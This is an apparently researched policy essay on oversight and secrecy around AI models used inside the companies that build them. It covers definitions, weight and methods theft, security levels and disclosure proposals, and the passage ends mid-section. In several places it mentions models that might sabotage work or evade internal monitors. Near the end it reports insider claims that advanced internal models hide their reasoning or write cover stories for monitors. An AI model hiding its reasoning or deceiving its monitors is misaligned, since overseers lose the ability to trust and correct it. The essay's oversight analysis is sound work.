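# Secrecy and Outside Oversight of AI Models Used Only Inside the Companies That Build Them

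## Models used inside AI companies before release, and who is meant to oversee them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models and sell access to them through chatbots and programming tools. They also use the models internally, mostly to write software and run experiments, and tend to start before customers get access. Some models are never released to customers. Outsiders see little of this internal use, and the companies have reasons for keeping it private, some of them good.

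A model is a very large file of numbers. Its builders begin with a program that contains billions of adjustable values, feed it text, code and images, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The final values are called the weights. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without knowing how its builders made it. That knowledge, called the methods, consists of the architecture (the plan of the calculation that uses the weights), the recipes for data and training, and the research findings behind them. A rival who learns only the methods cannot run the model right away, but can build a similar one with far fewer failed attempts. Capability facts are statements of what a model can do, such as a test score or the finding that it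 can break into a computer network, and they include neither the weights nor the methods.

### From training to release

A model first learns from raw data, and the company then trains it further to follow instructions, to solve problems by trial and reward, and to refuse requests that would help somebody do harm. Staff can use copies of the weights saved during this process, before the model is finished. A well-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and that the company set aside 24 hours to stress-test its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) before opening it to the company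 at large.

Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because it judged that general access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The release gap, the time between a model's first internal use and its public release, was therefore six weeks if the announcement counts as release, and otherwise was still growing in April.

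OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues think such gaps have since shortened, and for GPT-5 they cite three weeks of outside safety testing. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, three weeks is how long METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, had access before the launch. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. For recent models, outsiders often do not know how long the gap was.

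### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words but add that the system must be in operation, performing tasks and generating value, rather than still under construction. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and define an internally deployed model as one that a company uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research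 and maintaining core systems.

The privileged-task and exclusive-use definitions disagree less than they first appear to about models that are also sold to the public. A company may sell access to a model while running the same weights internally without the filters that block dangerous requests, and with access to private code and permission to launch training runs. The privileged-task definition clearly covers the internal version. Whether the exclusive-use definition does depends on what counts as a "system". If a system is just a model, the definition excludes this one because it is on sale, and a company could exempt its most consequential internal work by selling a more restricted version of the same model. Charnock and colleagues fear that result. But Stix and colleagues say explicitly that a system is more than weights and architecture, and includes things like prompts and the databases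 a model draws on. On that reading, the internal version is a separate system that nobody outside the company can use, so the definition covers it. Kwon and Casper evidently mean to cover it too, since they warn that internal systems can carry different risks from public ones "built from the same underlying model".

Definitions of internal use differ in which cases they cover. Suppose staff use exactly the product that customers buy, with the same filters, to work on the code that trains the next model. It is hard to identify any system exclusive to the company, yet an error or sabotage would still carry over into the next model. Only Charnock and colleagues' privileged-task definition clearly covers this case. But one of Kwon and Casper's examples is a system that analyses users' private behaviour to optimise what keeps them engaged. Charnock and colleagues' definition seems to exclude that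 system, even if nobody outside the company had ever used the model, because every task on their list belongs to AI development. Delaney and colleagues instead count all unreleased models, plus any in-house version of a public model with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

Charnock and colleagues propose a distinction like the one used here between internally deployed and unreleased models. A model is internally deployed if the company's own staff or systems use it for real work, whether or not outsiders can use it too. It is unreleased if it exists inside the company but neither customers nor the public can get access to it. Mythos Preview was both in March 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the same was true of three later Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026.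 A finished model that nobody runs is unreleased but not deployed, and it can still be a risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned in January 2025 that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable threat, because someone might steal them.

### What changes when the user is the developer

AI companies train the models they release to customers to refuse harmful requests, and they add content filters and usage rules. Their own staff may get a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept this because they control the environment, the users are employees, and fewer restrictions mean better performance. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards for internal use because there are no customers to reassure.

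Much of this was inference when Stix and colleagues wrote, and they called their comparison speculative. More evidence is now available. Delaney and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card (the technical document that a company publishes about a model) for Mythos Preview, which confirms that helpful-only snapshots existed alongside the standard model during training. Anthropic's researchers used one of them in a trial of whether the model helps people with virology protocols. This is a good reason to have such a version, since researchers can learn little about what a model knows by testing a version that refuses to answer. It also means that customers never have access to the most dangerous form of a model.

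Internal and customer-facing models differ in their permissions as much as in their safeguards. A customer reaches the model through an interface that meters and logs each request, and the model cannot access the company's servers. An internal system may read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, and an employee with the right access can rewrite its standing instructions. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues could find no public evidence of which permissions companies granted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provided some in June 2026. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. The company estimates that a person would have needed two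 to three days. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, so it now checks much of the code it wrote itself, while engineers direct and review the work.

After a public release, users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors test it, all without needing the company's permission. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals, so a regulator cannot independently find out which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Companies sell products in versions because customers want stability, but an internal system can change continuously, through further training or a new connection to another tool, so there may be no obvious time to inspect it. Decisions about internal use also come before decisions about release, because a model that does research today helps determine what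 the company sells later, and how soon.

### The scale of automated AI research

That last point has grown more pressing with automated AI research, the use of AI systems to write code, run experiments and develop later AI systems. The figures on its scale come mostly from the companies. Three from Anthropic, all self-reported, give an idea:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, against a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. For September 2026 the company put Claude's share of code contributions above 90%, in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October before selling shares to the public.
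- In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.
- The value of Claude's internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. It had passed the company's monthly personnel costs, stock pay aside, in April, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

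There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes in it that several of its operating metrics have not been verified by a third party. The figures also serve as advertising, since Anthropic sells Claude as a programmer. The prospectus reports that the average engineer contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that an earlier version of that figure, eightfold, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

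METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 and arrived at a much smaller figure for what matters most, the pace at which the models improve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. In informal polls, staff had put their own gain at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. An overseer who heard only "45 times" would have quite a different picture of the company from one who heard only "about twice", though doubling is still a lot. Until METR's study, the public had little but company statements to go on. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown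 University, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by the companies.

### The four overseers

For most products, testing before sale is enough because the main risk falls on the buyer. METR argued in 2025 that powerful AI models are different. Before launch, a thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the company's own systems. If people outside the company bear part of the risk from the day staff begin to use a model, then somebody other than its builders has reason to oversee it. Four parties have some claim to that role.

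The board of directors is the closest overseer. It is meant to supervise management on behalf of the company and its owners, and it has a stronger claim to internal information than any outsider. It can replace the chief executive or order a project to stop, but how freely it can do so depends on who holds the shareholder votes. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the seven founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary issue.

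Government acts for people who have no stake in the company, and only it can require reports, punish false ones and change the law. In other dangerous industries, it starts overseeing the work before there is a product. Kwon and Casper cite the US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and the drug regulator, which sees trial protocols before testing begins. California, New York and the European Union now have AI rules that touch on internal use, though Kwon and Casper find gaps in all of them.

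An outside evaluator such as METR brings technical skill and some independence from the company. It can publish its judgement but cannot stop the company from acting, and it depends on the company for access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication.

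The public would bear the harm. Its members make no decisions about particular models, but they do decide what to buy, whom to elect and what to believe. In 2025, METR gave the example of a company with an image generator that can fake any photograph. People can be fooled by the model's images unless they know it exists and trust photographs less as a result.

None of these four obviously needs a copy of the weights. A director deciding whether a model may launch training runs needs the worst test results, and a voter may need only a fair account of how fast AI development is moving. Yet even that account can rest on evidence a company will not release. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted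 that this made METR's work harder to check. Publishing what drives the speed-up, he wrote, "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right, but the public still has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. The problem is to work out what each overseer needs to know, and how each can learn it without helping a thief.

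## The security case for keeping internal research secret

McCandlish's worry about handing out a roadmap is part of a larger case for secrecy, which rests on four claims:

1. Capable thieves want what AI companies have.
2. A model that can do research is worth more to a thief than one that only answers customers.
3. Each additional person or document that holds a secret adds a way to lose it.
4. Telling rivals about progress makes them race.

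Each of these claims is at least partly true. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets something different from a rival who hears that the model exists, so it matters what each claim would justify hiding.

### What has already got out

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Two people familiar with the incident said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to a New York Times report republished in The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker therefore got at least fragments of OpenAI's methods, but not its model weights. OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no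 information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed no foreign state was involved and saw no threat to national security. The breach became public in July 2024.

Model weights have also leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both seem to have leaked through outsiders whom the company had trusted with a copy, without a break-in.

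Leaked keys have exposed models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 13 July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency posted a script containing a private xAI key on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone who found the key could query at least 52 of the company's language models, including one created four days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site. The key still worked after the script was taken down. In May the site had reported that another leaked xAI key gave access for two months to models custom-made to work with internal data from Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. Leaking a key is less serious than losing a model's weights, because someone with a key can use the model but cannot download it, and the company can cancel the key. However, RAND lists training a copy on a model's answers among the ways to steal it.

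Other cases involve employees. A federal jury convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing information about the company's AI chips in 2022 and 2023 to benefit China. The US Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged an engineer from OpenAI's product team with hiding a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. His lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character and noted that prosecutors charged him with illegal recording and did not claim that he stole trade secrets or worked for another state. OpenAI had been warning its staff about spying for some time. In one of its training scenarios, described in Mint's *AI companies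 play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a stranger brings a child to a playground and asks an employee friendly questions about work.

None of these cases involved a foreign intelligence service stealing the weights of a frontier model, but such a theft could have gone unreported or unnoticed. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that class stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. This also makes it hard for outsiders to test whether such thefts happen, since they would hear nothing either way.

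The potential harm from someone else getting hold of a company's best model has grown. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that it would "probably not" do great harm to society if somebody else owned the company's latest technology. Anthropic has since held back Mythos Preview, so it could hardly give the same answer about its best model today.

### Five levels of security

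RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Most are ordinary, such as unpatched software, bribes and badly configured servers. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. Its later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to methods. The right-hand column below lists some of the measures it added for methods. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

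| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some measures for guarding methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with less money and real access | Formal compartments with code words; software that flags unusual staff behaviour |
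| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments; strict rules on foreign travel |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

RAND is more cautious about its highest security level, SL5, than about SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely" stop most of the attackers it is meant to withstand, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims a level is relying on its own assessment.

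Few companies claim to meet a particular RAND security level (SL). In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) thought it impossible to say exactly where each company stood. They quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, which claimed that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 confines weights to servers, but a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would fail that level. The first version of a technical standard for SL5, the highest level, appeared only in May 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

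If SL2 is anywhere near typical, a state agency that wants a company's secrets can probably get them, while a regulator with no legal right to ask cannot, so secrecy works best against people who follow the rules. Weak security is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these secrets matter to national security. Delaney and Acharya suggest that companies might believe the claim and still underspend because strong protection is expensive and slows research, and a less careful rival may get to the most powerful systems first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies can reach the upper security levels without government help, for instance with vetting staff and building shielded facilities. A company that takes the threat of foreign intelligence services seriously will therefore end up telling its own government a good deal about what it has to protect.

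### Why a thief would want the research model

Delaney and Acharya argue that a state that wants to lead in AI, rather than follow closely behind, must steal a company's internal model while it is new. Once a company releases a model, anyone can pay to use it and competitors can study its answers. Stealing the weights at that point still gives the thief a copy without filters or monitoring, but the company has usually moved on to something better. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can also run it around the clock to help build the next one. Training its own model instead would cost the state close to a billion dollars and require chips that US export controls are meant to keep from China. Delaney and Acharya fear that after such a theft China, which can build power plants faster than the US, would pull ahead permanently.

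Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that stolen weights give the thief only one model, while stolen methods improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The difference is smaller if the stolen model is good enough at research, because the thief can use it to look for new methods.

Stealing a company's methods could greatly reduce the computing a rival needs to train a model. According to the same paper, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A thief whose methods were a year out of date could therefore steal the current ones and get the same result with about 35% of the computing. On a billion-dollar training run, that would save about $650 million if computing were the only cost. The paper's real example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company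 whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using roughly a tenth of the computing. Better methods explain at least part of that, which supports keeping valuable methods secret. But DeepSeek need not have stolen them. Rivals often discover the same methods independently, which weakens the case for secrecy, and the paper notes that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks.

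Running a stolen model is cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that models of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run. Doing research with one is harder, because experiments need a lot of computing and people who know what to do with the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that was with Anthropic's chips and staff. A thief with a tenth of the computing should expect a much smaller speedup, though it could still sell what it stole to someone better equipped.

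The value of stealing a model early also depends on how long the company uses it before release. If staff start using a model six weeks before launch, a thief who takes the weights on the first day gains six weeks over one who takes them at launch. If the company keeps the model to itself for a year, or never sells it, the gain could be large. So the argument is strongest for the models that outsiders know least about. It supports guarding their weights very closely, but it is less clear that it supports hiding their existence, because a competent spy will assume that every frontier company has a better model in house than the ones it sells.

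### How many people can keep a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the fullest support for the idea that every extra holder of a secret adds risk. They consulted 20 experts in security and AI research, in a workshop in May 2025 and by correspondence, who strongly agreed that the greatest danger to the secrecy of methods comes through people. A model's weights are so large that a company can keep them on a few servers and monitor what leaves, but a method may be small enough to pass on in a phone call or at a party. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was that sort of idea. They mainly recommend dividing research into compartments and giving each person access to as few as possible. Their evidence is expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often secrets leak as the number of holders grows, but more holders almost certainly means more leaks.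 For example, OpenAI executives told the whole staff about the company's break-in, and some fifteen months later a newspaper published two people's accounts of it.

The usual reply to the worry that outside overseers will leak secrets is that they are few compared with staff, but this is reassuring only for secrets that many employees know. If each person who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks when n people know it is 1 − 0.999^n. For a secret that 1,000 employees share, that chance is 63.2%, and ten outside overseers raise it to 63.6%. For a secret that five people share, it is 0.5%, and the same ten overseers triple it. I made up the one-in-a-thousand figure, but any small number gives the same pattern.

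So the reply holds for facts that much of the staff already knows, such as that a model exists and roughly how good it is, but not for a closely held training recipe, which an overseer seldom needs.

Leaks are not really independent, because a spy looks for the weakest holder of a secret, and that may well be a government office. Several US intelligence agencies appear on RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. An agency that collected detailed reports from every AI company would be a single attractive target. This is a good reason to keep methods out of those reports, and to worry more about the documents than about the few people who read them.

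The companies have themselves given more people and systems access to their secrets. Mint reports that they have quickly hired thousands of people, who often move between rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant able to read most of a company's code may show researchers material they aren't cleared to see. At SL4 they would ban any assistant that runs outside the company's own machines. A company that lets its models work across its code has accepted this kind of risk for the sake of speed, and the added risk from a few outside evaluators looks modest by comparison.

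### Racing on news and racing on rumour

There is much less evidence that disclosure makes rivals race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term. But he worried that around the arrival of very advanced AI, openness about source code and science could tighten the competition so much that any developer who slowed down for safety would lose. He thought openness about capabilities would only "possibly" have the same effect, and that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run.

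*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, puts the worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams try to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. As one would expect, the danger rises with more teams and more hostility between them. More surprisingly, teams also take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities and their own. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has shown that real companies behave this way. Still, Stix and colleagues describe incentives that would push companies in that direction. If automated AI research lets whoever is ahead pull further ahead, a company that learns a rival is leading has a reason to hurry.

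Secrecy does not stop a race, however, because rivals will guess at what they don't know. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programmes. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. AI companies know more about one another than the superpowers did, since they hire each other's staff and can test each other's products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as one that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Secrecy about capabilities mostly leaves rivals to guess the size of a lead, and fearful rivals may well overestimate it.

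The companies' own conduct also counts against the claim. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it had a model able to win a gold medal at the world's leading mathematics competition, months before it planned to release the model. Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude leads. Rivals learn from these announcements that somebody is ahead, and the companies use them to attract customers, staff and investors. A company that makes such announcements can hardly say that telling a regulator the same sort of fact would be dangerous. The racing argument is in any case about what rivals learn, so it applies to publication but has little force against a confidential report.

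### What the case does and does not protect

The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard weights and methods, and the value of a research model is a reason to guard them most closely before release. Each additional person who knows a training recipe adds risk, which is a reason to limit how many employees and inspectors know it. None of these reasons requires a company to hide a model's existence or capabilities from its board or government. The claim about racing is the only one of the four that directly concerns facts about what a model can do, and it has the weakest evidence.

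The people who press the security case hardest still seem to support some outside oversight. Delaney and Acharya, who describe unreleased models as what adversaries "desperately want to steal", want the US government to require more transparency about the most capable internal systems and how companies use them. Stix and colleagues would share capabilities, test results and safety measures only with selected staff and government agencies that have clearance. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly reveal everything about their defences, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

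One exception is that a competitor who learns what a model can do can sometimes infer that a particular line of research works, without having to test it. This depends on the fact disclosed and how much detail comes with it, so a company that wants to keep an ability secret on security grounds should have to explain what a thief or rival could do with the knowledge.

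## What a company could disclose about an internal model, and what each fact gives away

If a company may hide a fact only when it can say what a thief or rival would do with it, the kind of fact matters a lot. Besides weights, methods and capability facts, a company holds information about an internal model's usage, safeguards and incidents. Usage facts cover which tasks the company assigns the model, how long the model works without supervision, and how much computing power it uses. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and rules meant to prevent harm, and information about them includes their known weaknesses. Incidents are occasions when something went wrong, such as when a model got around a restriction.

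| Information | Worth to a thief | Worth to a rival | Worth to an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | The same, but too risky for a law-abiding company to use | Very little, since an overseer can test the model on the company's computers |
| Methods | Cheaper training of every later model | Fewer failed experiments, sometimes for only a few weeks | Occasional, mainly for judging how fast research will speed up |
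| Capability facts | A reason to choose this target | The size of the gap, and sometimes a hint about which research works | High: what the model could do in the wrong hands or on its own |
| Usage facts | Hints about which systems the model can reach | Ideas for automating its own research, or early news of a training run | High: how far an error or sabotage could spread |
| Safeguards and their weaknesses | Little from a general description, a great deal from an unrepaired weakness | Ideas for its own safeguards | High: whether the company would catch a thief or a misbehaving model |
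| Incidents | Little once the company has fixed the cause | A warning, and something to use against the company in public | High: a check on what the company says about its safeguards |

Thieves and rivals gain most from weights and methods, which overseers can mostly do without. The main exception is when overseers need to judge the pace of research. To judge whether Anthropic's models would keep improving faster, METR had to look at what was causing the speed-up and whether a shortage of chips, data or ideas would soon end it. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks,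 so readers can't form their own view. Such an analysis is closely tied to a company's methods, but it is also what an overseer most needs.

### Fifteen questions for a company

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal so far, listing 15 example questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under each heading, they also consider how the answers could harm the company.

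On capabilities, they would ask how the internal model relates to the released ones, such as whether it is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. They would also ask for scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research, any sudden jump in a skill such as hacking, and the share of in-house computing used to run models on privileged tasks. They accept that the answers could reveal strategy, including a new training run long before release. Rivals who saw a company shift computing towards internal use might also hurry to do the same. To limit these risks, they suggest telling regulators about the model's family first and the public a little later, and publishing computing figures as a normalised index or broad summary instead of a raw total. If that still revealed too much, the figures would go only to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, or into a confidential report.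 Because the tests are expensive to run, companies would report new scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

The usage questions cover what the model works on, how long it runs without a person steering it (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the company's main training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers could expose how a company organises its research or give a competitor a new idea. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish broad categories and give the details to trusted outsiders. This goes only slightly beyond what companies already disclose. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex itself.

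Charnock and colleagues divide safety mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. A description of the training will rarely help anyone get around it, but details of a monitor might help a thief or the model itself evade that monitor. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies send details of safeguards to outside reviewers through encrypted channels and publish a redacted version. They would also ask whether companies have tried to make their models fool the monitors.

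The governance questions cover forbidden uses, rules for staff, who has access, which worrying behaviours the company looks for and what it plans to do if it finds them. Little of this helps a thief, and the main risk to the company is that the answers will look bad.

For companies that find 15 questions too many, Charnock and colleagues pick four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
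- Broadly, how do the internal model's abilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

None of these questions requires a test score or a computing figure, so a company could answer them in a few pages without revealing its methods.

### Where the remedies run out

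Charnock and colleagues rely most on summaries as a remedy, but a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. METR, which had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Evidence of rapid progress is some of the most sensitive information a company has, so it is likely to be among the first things cut. But someone with only the public version would have misjudged the most important question, how fast development was accelerating, with no way to notice the mistake.

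Private disclosure can correct this if the recipient is free to speak. For its review of Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR then published its finding that the section on risks from automated R&D did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticized the sample size of a staff survey and the framing of the survey's questions, among other things. Neither criticism exposed a valuable secret, and the company's own reviewers could have raised both.

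The remedies work least well on findings that damage only a company's reputation. Suppose a company lets a model change its training code and hardly anyone checks the changes. A summary can soften this and a confidential report can keep it out of the newspapers, but a regulator may still find it alarming. Charnock and colleagues admit that they can't solve this problem. They argue that finding a weakness early is worth the embarrassment, and that US and European rules already require some of the same information. I think they concede too much by listing embarrassment among the risks of disclosure. Embarrassment does harm the company, but it doesn't justify secrecy on security grounds, and disclosure is meant to alert regulators to bad practices.

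A better argument for some confidentiality is that companies may stop looking for unflattering findings if they must publish every one, a worry that Charnock and colleagues take from METR. Asking a company whether it has stress-tested its safeguards partly solves this, because a company that has avoided looking must then say so. Reviewers who promise confidentiality may also get franker answers. Publication could also backfire if companies point to a competitor with weaker rules and conclude that their own are good enough.

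All these remedies depend on the answers being true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think its incentive to mislead is weak because the reports leave a written record. A written record deters a company only if the company expects someone to check it against the facts later. A report about an internal model is therefore much more useful when an outsider can also test the model.

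### Three hard cases

A test score is clearly a capability fact and not a method, but a result that proves something possible is harder to classify. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers made more than 150 years ago. It also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs. Without first spending a billion dollars to find out, a rival who hears this learns that a language model can do mathematics at that level. Similarly, after Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that an atomic bomb was feasible, though not how to build one.

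A company gives away more when it explains how it got a result like this. A rival that reads "Our model proved this theorem" learns that the goal is achievable. If the company adds "after we rewarded it for proofs that a computer could check," the rival also learns a method for achieving it. The company can usually publish the result without the method.

Computing power is a harder case, because a change in how a company uses its chips can reveal a training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a 2025 estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that one very large run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. If a company published the share of its chips used for training, and that share rose from 20% to 50% in a month, every competitor would know that a large run had started. Normalising the figure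 would not help, because an index rising from 1 to 2.5 shows the same jump. A quarterly average would blur the start of the run, since it would be only 30% if the run began in the last month. Publishing the figure six months late would hide the run until it had finished, but would be useless to an overseer who wanted to ask about safety before the new model existed. The same number should therefore go to a government at once and to the public later. Charnock and colleagues' question is safer because it covers only the computing used to run models in house, which a new training run need not change much.

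A company could also disclose known weaknesses in its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Until Anthropic repaired them, each would have helped a dishonest employee or a model trying to avoid notice. Software companies face the same problem and have a workable practice for it. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after the repair.

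That habit doesn't work when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Mills, citing unnamed insiders, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If companies waited for a fix before disclosing this, the public might never learn of it. They can say that a type of monitoring is getting less reliable without explaining how to defeat it. OpenAI did so in the same essay where it disclosed a number that AI companies normally keep private.

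### OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay with a graph of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. AI companies usually closely guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

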